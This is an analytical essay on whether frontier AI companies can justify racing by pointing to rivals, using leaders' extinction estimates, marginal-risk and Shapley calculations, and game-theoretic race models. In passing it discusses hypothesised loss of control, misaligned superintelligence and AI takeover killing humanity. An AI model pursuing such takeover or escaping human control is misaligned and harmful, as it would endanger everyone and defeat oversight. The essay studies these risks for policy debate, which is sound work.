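# Can an AI company justify joining a dangerous race because others would run it anyway?

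## The argument and the assumptions it needs

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In 2026 there are only a handful, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Some of their leaders and employees say publicly that the technology could kill everyone, yet the companies keep building it. A common defence is that rivals would build it anyway, so one more developer, if it is careful, adds little to the danger and may reduce it. This defence combines two arguments that need different assumptions.

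### What the builders say about extinction

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, gave the plainest recent estimate (alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend). In September 2026, while backing a colleague who had resigned in protest, he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). This was his personal view, not a company figure. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he also said the risk from today's models is low. He worries about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which researchers do not yet have a plan to align.

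Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a higher probability for a vaguer outcome. On 17 September 2025 an interviewer asked him for his p(doom), the field's slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. He disliked the term but put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, as quoted in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Musk estimated a 10 to 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome in March 2025 and still called the risk "not zero" in July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'*.

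Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, gives estimates for shorter periods. Inc. Russia reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Channel 24's *Член совета директоров OpenAI заявляет, что уже через год мы можем оказаться* gives a second-hand account of a November lecture in which he put the chance of misaligned AI making normal human life impossible within a year at about 20%. He also compared the odds of an AI takeover, if developers go as fast as they can, to a coin toss. If that report is right, he thinks the danger depends heavily on how developers behave.

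Some people mean literal extinction by "doom" and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026), so Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's 10% cannot be compared directly. There is also no data to test such estimates against. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim has to be disprovable. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who runs his own AI company, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. But people with no AI to sell are worried too. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity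 at 10% or more.

The exact risk estimate matters less to the ethics of taking part than the fact that the people building AI believe something close to it. Leaders who put the risk at 10 or 25% need a special excuse for taking part because, as Axios pointed out, almost nobody would accept such odds from an aircraft, a drug or a nuclear reactor. They wouldn't need one if they thought the risk was negligible.

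The companies have nonetheless continued. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and trading began in November. When it filed, it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also told them that each new version of its Claude model "directly accelerates development of the next", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

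### Two arguments that share a premise

A relative-contribution argument is one that justifies joining the race by comparing one developer's contribution to risk with what others contribute or would contribute. Total risk here means the probability of extinction from AI, whichever developer causes it.

The small-difference version runs like this:

1. Other developers will build frontier AI whether or not this one does.
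2. Their work already carries most of the risk, so total risk is almost the same with this developer as without it.
3. An act that leaves total risk almost unchanged is permissible, even if the activity it belongs to is very dangerous.
4. So this developer may take part.

Katja Grace described the psychology behind the argument in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022). If a person expects others to take a harmful action anyway, taking it seems to do less additional harm. If many people reason this way about dangerous AI systems, each has a reason to deploy one, even those who would have refused had the decision been theirs alone. Grace explained this incentive but did not excuse acting on it. The third premise says that acting on it is permissible, which is a moral claim that no fact about rivals can establish.

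Grace distinguishes the relative-contribution argument, which appeals to what others will do, from another way a contribution can look small. One of her imagined decision-makers could call off the largest model yet built, but thinks it has only a 1% chance of being the dangerous one and does not want to wreck a career over that. Here the act looks tolerable because its own risk is low, whether or not any rival exists.

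Musk has come close to the small-difference version. He told *The Economist* in July 2026 that "even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't", and that one could be sad about the acceleration of AI "or join the club", as quoted in MyJoyOnline's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount*. But according to RTVI's *«А как быть с дефицитом ресурсов?»*, he added in the same interview that even if a button existed that would stop AI development, pressing it would probably be a mistake. His reasoning therefore doesn't depend on being unable to stop the race, and the abundance he expects from AI seems to matter at least as much to him as what rivals would do.

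The safer-competitor version asks for more and promises more:

1. Other developers will build frontier AI whether or not this one does.
2. Whoever first reaches some decisive capability will largely determine whether humanity survives.
3. Extinction is less likely if this developer gets there first than if a rival does. The difference between the two probabilities is the risk gap.
4. By taking part, this developer wins some of the rivals' chances of being first, or makes the rivals themselves more careful, and the resulting fall in risk outweighs any risk it adds.
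5. It is right to do what lowers total risk.
6. So this developer is right to take part.

Anthropic is the best-known user of this argument. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He described the company's middle way as a "race to the top", in which a developer shows that careful work can succeed commercially and so gets companies to compete on safety. Besides safety, he counts the diseases that AI might cure as a reason to build it. In a June 2026 post, Anthropic applied the same comparison to speed, writing that slowing down would be good, but not if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up".

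Apart from their opening premise, the two versions have little in common. The small-difference version lets a developer answer its critics but gives it no reason to want to win. Any company in the race can use it, reckless or careful, and all of them can use it at once. Only a developer less dangerous than the rivals it displaces can use the safer-competitor version. This version also gives the developer a reason to try hard, because a careful company far behind the leaders doesn't displace any of them.

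The assumptions are also in tension. A company with enough influence to improve the outcome could also make it worse, so if doubts arise about how careful it is, it cannot then claim that its presence hardly matters.

A Bloomberg Opinion column carried by Mint objects to Anthropic's reasoning because "under that logic, nothing can make it stop". That goes too far, since the safer-competitor version of the argument no longer recommends taking part once rivals agree to stop, or once the developer is no safer than they are. The objection is harder to dismiss as a concern about who decides, because the company judges for itself whether it is still the safer one. As the columnist noted, it was making that judgement while preparing a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

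### Marginal risk and the net effect of participation

Much of the dispute comes from confusing two quantities. A developer's marginal risk is the total risk if it participates minus the total risk if it doesn't, assuming everyone else behaves the same either way. The net effect of its participation is calculated the same way, but includes how rivals, governments and the public respond.

Write R for total risk. Let A stand for how everyone else behaves if the developer stays out, and B for how they behave if it takes part. Then:

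- marginal risk = R(in, A) − R(out, A)
- net effect = R(in, B) − R(out, A)

The difference between them, R(in, B) − R(in, A), is the part of the change that comes from other people's responses. Suppose, for illustration, that total risk would be 20% without a certain company, and 20.2% with it if nobody else changed anything. The marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. If the company's arrival leads rivals to cut months of testing and total risk ends up at 23%, the net effect is an increase of 3 points. If rivals copy its safety measures instead and total risk ends up at 18%, the net effect is a reduction of 2 points. The marginal risk is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine whether the company should have entered.

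Defenders who are accused of speeding up the race don't fully answer the charge by replying that rivals would have built the technology anyway. Even if that is true, the rivals might have built it later or tested it more. The same mistake can lead defenders to count the good effects of competition but not the bad ones. Amodei's "race to the top" argument is that other companies become safer because they compete with Anthropic. Anyone who counts that benefit must also count the haste that the same competition may cause.

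Critics make the opposite mistake when they treat a leader's estimate of total risk as the harm done by that leader's company. Amodei's 25% was an estimate of the risk from AI as a whole. It would equal the net effect of Anthropic's participation only if there were no risk without Anthropic, and nobody claims that.

### Three patterns behind the dispute

In a race dynamic, each developer's progress pushes the others to move faster or spend less on safety. Two newspapers chasing the same story, for example, might each cut an hour of fact-checking because the other might print first. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found something like this in the company's prospectus, which he reads as saying that Anthropic plans to have AI do more and more of the company's research and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation Hubinger was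 supporting, said that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first", as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. When a race dynamic is strong, marginal risk is a poor guide to the net effect because it relies on the false assumption that everyone else's behavior stays the same.

In a collective action problem, each party does what suits it given the others' conduct, and all end up worse off than if they had agreed. When the front rows at a stadium stand up to see better, the rows behind stand too, and everyone ends up standing for the same view they had while seated. Grace's many independent deployers are in this position if each would rather that nobody deployed. A developer that would prefer the race to a joint halt, as Musk apparently would, does not face this problem, and an enforceable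 agreement to halt would take away something it wants.

A harm is overdetermined when more than one cause would have been enough to produce it. For example, two tenants each leave a bath running overnight, and either bath alone would have ruined the ceiling below. The small-difference version of the argument is most persuasive in cases like this, because each tenant can truthfully say that the ceiling would have been ruined anyway. But these cases also give the most reason to be suspicious of it, since both tenants can say this even though their baths ruined the ceiling.

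AI risk may not fit this pattern. If rivals were certain to cause extinction, one more developer could not add to the risk. But the builders themselves mention a 10 to 25% chance of extinction. At those odds, humanity would most likely survive the rivals' work, and another developer could still cause extinction. Its contribution is negligible only if its own work is very safe, or if the danger lies in the technology itself, so that if its AI would kill everyone, the rivals' AI would have done so too.

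### Four questions for every case

Each of the following questions tests an assumption that at least one version of the argument cannot do without.

1. **Would others really proceed?** Both versions assume so. "Proceed" covers a good deal, though: rivals might carry on more slowly, with less money or fewer skilled staff, or stop short of the capability that makes the technology deadly.
2. **Is this developer really safer?** The safer-competitor version needs a lower probability of extinction if this developer gets there first. Sincere concern and published safety research are evidence for that, but they are not the same thing.
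3. **Does its entry change how others behave?** The answer decides how far the net effect of participation departs from marginal risk, and in which direction. The responses that count include those of governments and the public as well as those of competitors.
4. **Are some acts wrong even if they lower the total?** Someone who judges acts only by their results will say no. Someone else may hold that it is wrong to impose a one-in-ten chance of death on people who never agreed to it, even when refusing would leave them facing worse odds from another company.

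## A calculation with three developers

The small-difference version of the argument works only if marginal risk is small, but David Krueger thinks companies should never use marginal risk as an excuse. Krueger teaches at the University of Montreal and the research institute Mila, according to *David Krueger*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He spent six months helping to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute and left in early 2024. Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* reports that Krueger considers extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course.

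### A division and its correction

In *Marginal risk is BS*, Krueger also argues that one developer's marginal risk is far from trivial. There are three to ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts, so on a naive view each accounts for a tenth to a third of total risk. If total risk were 25%, each would account for 2.5 to 8.3 percentage points. Krueger doubts that dividing a chance of human extinction by three, or even by ten, makes it acceptable.

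A commenter replied that division is the wrong operation and made up an example to show why. It has three developers and these assumptions:

- Each has an 80% chance, independent of the others, of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone.
- Each has a 10% chance of aligning that system well enough that it doesn't.
- Each is about equally likely to get there first. The first system decides the outcome, because a well-aligned one would stop misaligned ones from arising later.

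With one developer, extinction happens if it builds superintelligence (an 80% chance) and fails to align it (a 90% chance), so the total risk is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. With two, the chance that neither builds it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so there is a 96% chance that somebody does. Whoever is first has a 90% chance of failing to align it, which makes the total risk 0.96 × 0.9 = 86.4%. With three, the chance that nobody builds it falls to 0.8%, and the total risk is 0.992 × 0.9 = 89.28%.

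| Developers | Chance that someone builds superintelligence | Total risk | Added by the latest arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds about a thirty-first of the total risk, whereas Krueger's division would assign it a third. Its share is small because it can change the outcome only if both rivals fail to build superintelligence, which happens 4% of the time. In those cases it adds a 72% risk, which comes to 2.88 percentage points overall (72% of 4%). The rest of the time, a rival builds superintelligence anyway, and the third developer's participation makes no difference because all three are equally bad at alignment.

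Krueger accepted the correction. He pointed out that he had written "naively", but agreed that the analysis was too naive and said he would edit the post. He wrote that harm from AI is overdetermined when there are several developers, and that his division is more accurate when the risk is smaller. By the commenter's method, for example, if each developer had a 1% chance of building superintelligence instead of 80%, total risk with three would be 2.67%, and the third developer would add 0.88 percentage points, almost exactly a third of the total.

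The marginal risk in the example is small because catastrophe is already very likely. A company that uses these numbers to argue that it adds little risk is also claiming an 86.4% chance that its rivals will kill everyone, far above the estimates that Amodei, Musk and Hubinger have given. With eight billion people alive, the 2.88 percentage points it adds still amount to about 230 million expected deaths.

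The example gives all three developers the same 10% chance of success at alignment, so it doesn't consider a safer competitor. If the third were better at alignment, it would still, by symmetry, come first in a third of the cases in which anyone builds superintelligence, or 33.07% of all cases. Its entry would leave total risk at 86.4% if it had an 18.7% chance of aligning its system, and any better chance would lower the risk. It needs nearly twice its rivals' chance to avoid raising total risk because its entry also makes it more likely that someone builds superintelligence.

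### First, last or average

Any of the three developers in the example could be counted as the third. Each can say that the other two would have gone ahead, and so claim responsibility for only 2.88 points. Those three shares add up to 8.64 points, which leaves more than 80 of the 89.28 points unassigned. If each developer is counted as the first instead, each is responsible for 72 points, and the shares add up to an impossible 216.

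The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a total in a way that avoids both results. Each party's share is the average of what it adds on arrival, taken over every order in which the parties could arrive. Three developers can arrive in six orders. Each is first in two of them, second in two and last in two, so its share is (72 + 14.4 + 2.88) ÷ 3 = 29.76 points.

| Order of arrival | One developer's share | Sum of the three shares |
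|---|---|---|
| First | 72 points | 216 points |
| Last | 2.88 points | 8.64 points |
| Average of all orders | 29.76 points | 89.28 points |

That average is a third of total risk, the same share Krueger's naive division gives, because identical parties have equal Shapley values. His method works for dividing responsibility among identical developers. The commenter instead calculated what would change if one of them dropped out.

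Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends using the Shapley value instead of the usual counterfactual measure, which, like marginal risk, compares the world with and without a given person. In one of his examples, ten people each copy and publish GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The first publication does all the damage, which he sets at 10 million units. Each person's counterfactual damage is zero, because the other nine would have published the model anyway. The Shapley value makes each person responsible for one million units.

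For a company deciding whether to enter, 2.88 points is the right figure if its two rivals will carry on regardless, because staying out would reduce risk by that much. Its fair share of the blame may be 29.76 points, but staying out would not remove that much risk. This reasoning holds only if the rivals do carry on. *EAs forgot what marginal means*, an essay addressed to effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with limited means), warns against convincing oneself that things that have not happened are inevitable. If all three developers stopped together, risk would fall by 89.28 points, about ten times the sum of their separate marginal risks.

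The figure of 72 points applies to a company with no competitors. It is too low for a pioneer whose entry causes two imitators to enter, because the net effect of the pioneer's participation is then the full 89.28 points.

A Shapley value would be useful if, for example, the three developers had to pay into a common insurance fund in proportion to the danger they create. Sempere also wants people to use it to make decisions. He imagines twenty people who can each do a separate project worth 10 units or join one worth 100 that needs all twenty. People who maximise their counterfactual impact join the big project, because each can claim the full 100, and together they produce 100. People who maximise their Shapley value work alone, because each would get 10 that way and only 5 from the big project, and together they produce 200. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*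 calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" where people cooperate.

That advice can fail when the others don't follow it. If nineteen people are firmly committed to the big project, the twentieth destroys 90 units of value by working alone. A developer whose rivals are just as committed is in a similar position, and it needs to know what its own choice will change.

Shapley values also depend on which parties are counted. Sempere gives the example of a charity that sends vaccination reminders in an Indian state. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one party, but only about 45,000 if the government counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. The same happens if we add a chipmaker that all three AI developers need in order to build anything. A developer then adds no risk in any order in which it arrives before the chipmaker. Each developer's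 share falls from 29.76 points to 9.12, even though it is no less dangerous than before, and the chipmaker's share is 61.92.

### When any failure is fatal

The commenter assumed that the first system settles the matter. Suppose instead that every developer builds superintelligence and that no system can restrain the others, so one failure anywhere is enough to kill everyone. If each of N developers has a chance q of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − q)^N. Then:

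total risk = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is 10%, a number chosen only for illustration, the total risk is 10% with one developer, 19% with two and 27.1% with three. The third developer adds 8.1 percentage points, a little under a third of the total, so Krueger's division is nearly right in this case.

Independence is a strong assumption, however. Krueger told the commenter that the main weakness he'd had in mind was that developers use similar technology, so their risks are correlated. At the extreme, either a flaw in the common method makes every developer's system deadly, or none is deadly. Total risk is then 10% however many developers there are, and the third adds nothing. In an intermediate case, with a 5% chance of a flaw common to all and a further 5% chance that each developer independently makes a fatal mistake, the third developer raises total risk from 14.26% to 18.55%, or by 4.3 points.

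A company can use correlation to defend the small-difference version, but this weakens the safer-competitor version. If the danger comes from a method that every developer uses, one developer's care makes little difference, and the gap in risk between developers closes. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin asks a defender of Anthropic whether there is any difference between being killed by OpenAI's AI and being killed by Anthropic's. Taken literally, the question assumes that both systems would be fatal, whereas the defence of Anthropic is that its system is less likely to be. But the question is a good one if failures are strongly correlated, because then Anthropic's system would also have killed everyone in most of the futures in which OpenAI's does.

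If any developer's failure is fatal, a safer competitor can lower the total risk only by making its rivals safer, because its own success does not prevent their failures. If two rivals each have a 10% chance of failure and behave as before, a newcomer with a 1% chance raises the total risk from 19% to 19.81%. Anyone who expects a careful company to do good by winning must therefore believe that the first system largely determines what happens afterward.

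### The break-even point for a careful entrant

In an argument about Anthropic on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk, a commenter put numbers on the safer-competitor version. The commenter suggested that someone at the company might put the chance of doom at 15% if Anthropic builds AGI and 30% if another company does. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Another participant objected that this difference counts only if Anthropic comes first and the others then don't build their own. The commenter agreed that the net effect was not 15 percentage points and said the figures were meant for whoever builds AGI first. On this view, the first developer wouldn't need a permanent monopoly, because it could still influence what people first use the technology for and what rules develop around it.

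Let p be the probability that the careful company comes first. Its entry may also speed up the race, and so add Δ percentage points to the risk whoever wins. Then:

total risk with entry = 15p + 30(1 − p) + Δ = 30 − 15p + Δ

Without the company, total risk is 30%. Its entry lowers that risk only if Δ, the risk added by extra haste, is below 15p percentage points. For one of four equally matched companies, p is 0.25, so joining lowers total risk if the extra haste adds less than 3.75 points.

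The result is sensitive to the risk gap. If the careful company's risk were 25% against the rivals' 30%, the gap would be 5 points, and entry would help only if Δ were below 5p, or 1.25 points at the same p. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the table only illustrates how they trade off.

| Chance of coming first | Largest tolerable Δ with a 15-point gap | Largest tolerable Δ with a 5-point gap |
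|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 25% | 3.75 points | 1.25 points |
| 50% | 7.5 points | 2.5 points |

To move down the table, a company has to raise its chance of coming first by going faster, which probably increases Δ and may also narrow the gap. Suppose it doubles its chance from 25% to 50% but cuts so much testing that its own risk rises from 15% to 25%. The largest tolerable Δ then falls from 3.75 points to 2.5, so the company's entry is harder to justify even though it is more likely to win.

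It also matters whom the company displaces, because its risk should be compared with that of the developer that would otherwise have come first. If a careful newcomer mostly takes researchers and customers from the next most careful company, whose risk is, say, 20%, the relevant gap in risk is 5 points, even if every other rival is at 30%.

Defenders can also argue that a company at the frontier might reduce the danger without winning. The LessWrong commenter suggested that it could lobby governments, do safety research, and adopt safety measures that competitors would copy so as not to look careless. If these take s points off total risk, entry helps when Δ is below 15p + s. With s at 2 points, even a company with no chance of coming first would do good, provided the haste it caused added less than 2 points of risk. It is hard to see how anyone could estimate s or Δ to within a point or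 two, but when the gap is narrow, an error of that size could change whether entry appears to help or harm.

The formula can favour entry even when the remaining risk is high. With p at 0.25 and no speed effect, total risk after the careful company enters is still 26.25%. The formula also compares only entering and staying out. Someone else in the thread replied that people at a company who hold such beliefs should say so publicly and ask the US government to stop everyone, including them, from building the technology.

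### Small steps and separate allowances

Krueger's other objections are to marginal risk as a standard for what a company may do, and they don't depend on his division being right. One is that a developer can meet the standard by taking smaller, more frequent steps, without slowing down overall. Suppose companies may release any model that adds no more than half a point to total risk. A company could still add six points in a year through twelve monthly releases, each within the limit. Krueger notes that a limit on how fast risk may rise would close this loophole for a developer working alone, but he hasn't seen anyone propose one.

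With several developers, even that would not be enough, because each gets its own allowance. In Krueger's example, ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month and the total rises by 10%, though none has done more than the others. He calls this a recipe for an incremental race to the bottom. A ceiling on total risk would deal with both problems, but a company could not tell from its own conduct alone whether the industry was below the ceiling.

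Krueger also asks whether people in any other dangerous line of work reason like this. He imagines a laboratory doing gain-of-function research, which can make germs more infectious or deadly in order to study them. Its security is so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its staff then learn of a second laboratory that is just as bad. Krueger thinks it obvious that the second laboratory's existence doesn't make their own conduct acceptable.

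He is right about the laboratory, but it would also be unjustified on a calculation of marginal risk. One such laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic over a year. With two independent laboratories, the chance that at least one does so is 21.4%, so the second adds about 10 percentage points, almost as much as the first. The example counts against a company that cites reckless rivals without calculating how much risk it would add, but not against the commenter's case, in which the added risk is small because the rivals have made disaster nearly certain.

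Medicine is a partial exception to Krueger's claim about other fields, since surgeons weigh the danger of operating against the danger of not operating. In the LessWrong argument about Anthropic, one participant used this comparison to defend taking some risks with AI. An opponent replied that a surgeon is not allowed to perform a dangerous operation on someone who has not consented.

Another commenter on Krueger's post objected that nobody justifies working on AGI by saying that the extra risk is small; people do it because they think their contribution improves the odds of a good future. Krueger replied that he was criticizing the adoption of marginal risk as an official standard, not particular people's justifications. He thinks that standard makes unacceptable risks look reasonable. His reply is fair, but it doesn't answer the safer-competitor version of the argument.

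Krueger's objection about cooperation applies to both versions. He argues that developers should agree not to build AI that poses unacceptable risks, and that marginal reasoning makes such an agreement harder. The commenter with the three-developer example agreed that the calculation ignores the possibility of coordination, and added that one party is more likely to defect when there are more of them. Now suppose that in this example two developers have a 20% chance of agreeing to stop, which would remove the risk altogether, and that adding a third developer cuts that chance to 15%. Total risk is then 69.1% with two developers and 75.9% with three, so the third adds 6.8 percentage points to the risk, instead of 2.88.

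Krueger also wrote that if a single project carries a risk of extinction as high as 80%, even a purely selfish developer would probably not want to go first. The developers' problem would then be trust, as in a stag hunt, where each hunter would gladly cooperate if sure of the others. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does.

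## Game models of a race with a shared catastrophe

The calculations so far have mostly taken the rivals' conduct as given, while game theory tries to explain it. Each player chooses the best reply to what it expects of the others, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. In such a model, whether rivals proceed is a result of everyone's choices, including those of the company that says they will proceed regardless.

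### How a newcomer changes its rivals' safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model of this kind at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Three quantities describe them:

- Capability, c, is a team's skill at building AI. Each team draws it at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- Safety, s, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
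- Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Each team has a skill level c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. Skill mostly determines who wins when µ is large, but when µ is small, a team can greatly improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions.

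Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the state of AI research at the time, since teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × se/µ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With n teams, those are 1/n of all cases, so the cut costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives:

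s = µ/(en)

total risk = 1 − µ/(en)

This holds when µ is below en. At or above en, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

With e and µ both at 1, total risk is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. A team gains the same from cutting safety however many rivals it has, but it loses less as more teams join, because it becomes less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

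Marginal risk is badly misleading here. Suppose a third team joins the race with two teams, each with a safety level of one half, and is exactly as careful as they are. If nobody reacts, the newcomer's marginal risk is zero, because whoever wins still has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. But in the new equilibrium all three teams cut their safety to one third and total risk rises to 67%, so the net effect of the third team's participation is an increase of almost 17 percentage points.

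Armstrong and colleagues did not study a newcomer that refuses to compete on safety, but their method extends to that case. If the third team always takes full precautions and the other two keep their safety level at one half, the third team wins about 4% of the time and total risk falls from 50% to 47.9%. But its rivals are then slightly less likely to win, so they lose less by cutting safety. They settle at a safety level of about 48%, which brings total risk back up to 49.9% and cancels nearly all of the careful team's benefit. The result depends on extreme enmity, and a careful team would win more often if skill counted for more. Still, a defender of the safer-competitor version needs some reason to think that real rivals would react less, or would copy the newcomer's precautions.

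### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also modeled races in which each team knows only its own capability, and races in which every team knows everyone's. If teams know only their own, the weak ones take the most risk, since they have little chance of winning otherwise. If capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and it can be more careful the larger its lead over the second. The table gives total risk from their formulas, with enmity set to 0.5.

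| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5 | Five teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 55.6% | 72.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

Teams in this model are always safest when they know no team's capability, including their own. But when enmity and µ are both low, as in the first two columns, teams that know every team's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues' summary that danger grows with information is therefore only roughly right.

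More teams mean more risk when capabilities are public. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk stays at zero until there are enough teams for en to exceed µ, and each extra team after that raises it. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. More teams can then mean less risk, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two. A company could cite this exception to defend joining the race, but frontier developers publish test scores with their new models, which puts them closer to the public case.

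In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, no team can decide to stop, and somebody always builds the AI. The model can therefore show how competition erodes safety, but not whether rivals would race at all if one developer stayed out, which matters for the relative-contribution argument. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust between them, and suggest that teams might agree to leave the equilibrium when it is very dangerous.

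### When the size of the catastrophe drops out

One might expect developers to hold back if the catastrophe were terrible enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. He models two players who can each deploy AGI. The first to do so is the leader and the other is the follower. V is the value of a safe AGI, π is the probability that it is safe, and I is the leader's cost of investing in it. D is what a catastrophe would cost each player, and S is the share of the prize that goes to the follower. The payoffs are:

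leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

A player wants to go first when leading pays more than following. Subtract the second line from the first and the catastrophe disappears:

leader − follower = (1 − 2S)πV − I

Tan thinks the winner would take nearly everything, so we can set S to 0. Each player then wants to deploy when V exceeds I/π. If π is 80% and I is 10 units, that threshold is 12.5 units, whether the loss from the catastrophe would be a thousand units or a million.

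Deploying leaves a player better off than if nobody had deployed only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With D at 1,000, this second threshold is 262.5. When V lies between 12.5 and 262.5, both players rush to deploy even though each expects to end up worse off than if neither had. Tan calls this range the suicide region. If D rises to 10,000, the upper threshold rises to 2,512.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region. He concludes that even a serious accident would probably not slow the race unless it led governments to change what the players stand to gain or lose.

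The algebra is correct, but it depends on what Tan assumes about the follower. The follower faces the full risk, (1 − π)D, because if one player waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous system. In other words, Tan has assumed that others proceed regardless. Without that assumption, let P(in) be the probability of catastrophe if a player deploys and P(out) the probability if it holds back. Then:

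gain from deploying = private benefit − [P(in) − P(out)] × D

D cancels out only if the two probabilities are equal. If a player's own move raises the total probability, a large enough D will outweigh any fixed private benefit. Tan makes a similar point by comparing AGI with a nuclear standoff. A state that holds back from a first strike preserves the peace, so the cost of nuclear war does deter it.

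Most real cases lie between these two. Suppose that if one player holds back, the other deploys only with probability r. The difference between P(in) and P(out) is then (1 − r)(1 − π). The table shows how valuable AGI must be before a player prefers to deploy, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Threshold if D = 1,000 | Threshold if D = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
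| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| 50% | 137.5 | 1,262.5 |
| 0% | 262.5 | 2,512.5 |

If there is even a one-in-ten chance that the rival would hold back, the size of the catastrophe matters again. With the larger D, that chance raises the threshold twenty-one-fold. So a company that relies on Tan's result has to be almost certain that its rivals wouldn't hold back.

Speeding up deployment can also raise the total probability of catastrophe, even when the rival is certain to deploy eventually. Tan assumes that the probability of safe deployment, π, rises with research time, τ, according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed at which researchers learn. If λ is 0.5 a year, a player whose entry cuts research time from three years to two raises the chance of catastrophe from 22% to 37%. Tan's comparison of leader and follower doesn't include this effect, because he gives both the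 same τ.

D also remains when one player is safer than the other. With S at 0, the gain from leading becomes:

leader − follower = π(self)V − I + D[π(self) − π(rival)]

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It expresses the safer-competitor version of the argument, and he names Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as people who reason this way. In the LessWrong example, the careful company has a 15% chance of causing doom and its rival has a 30% chance. If D is 1,000, the premium is 150 units. The careful company would then give up the 10 units needed to deploy first even if AGI had no commercial value, and it would be more eager to do so the more it feared catastrophe.

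That is sensible if the company's estimate is right and its rival will deploy. But two companies can't each be 15 points safer than the other. If both believe they are, at least one is wrong, yet each has a moral reason to hurry as well as a commercial one.

Tan's remedies change the payoffs. With the numbers above and D at 1,000, the loser would have to get about 49% of the prize before both players waited as long as is best for them jointly. Alternatively, a regulator could take a deposit from the leader and keep it if the leader deployed without a safety certificate. The full deposit would be 2D, which Tan admits nobody could pay if D were the damage from global ruin, but he thinks smaller deposits would still help.

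### Would a developer stop if others did?

Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the research organisation RAND. In that model, two players can keep cooperating once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The results differ largely because the RAND players choose before the race begins, when mutual restraint is still possible, whereas Tan's players are already racing and each assumes that the other is speeding up.

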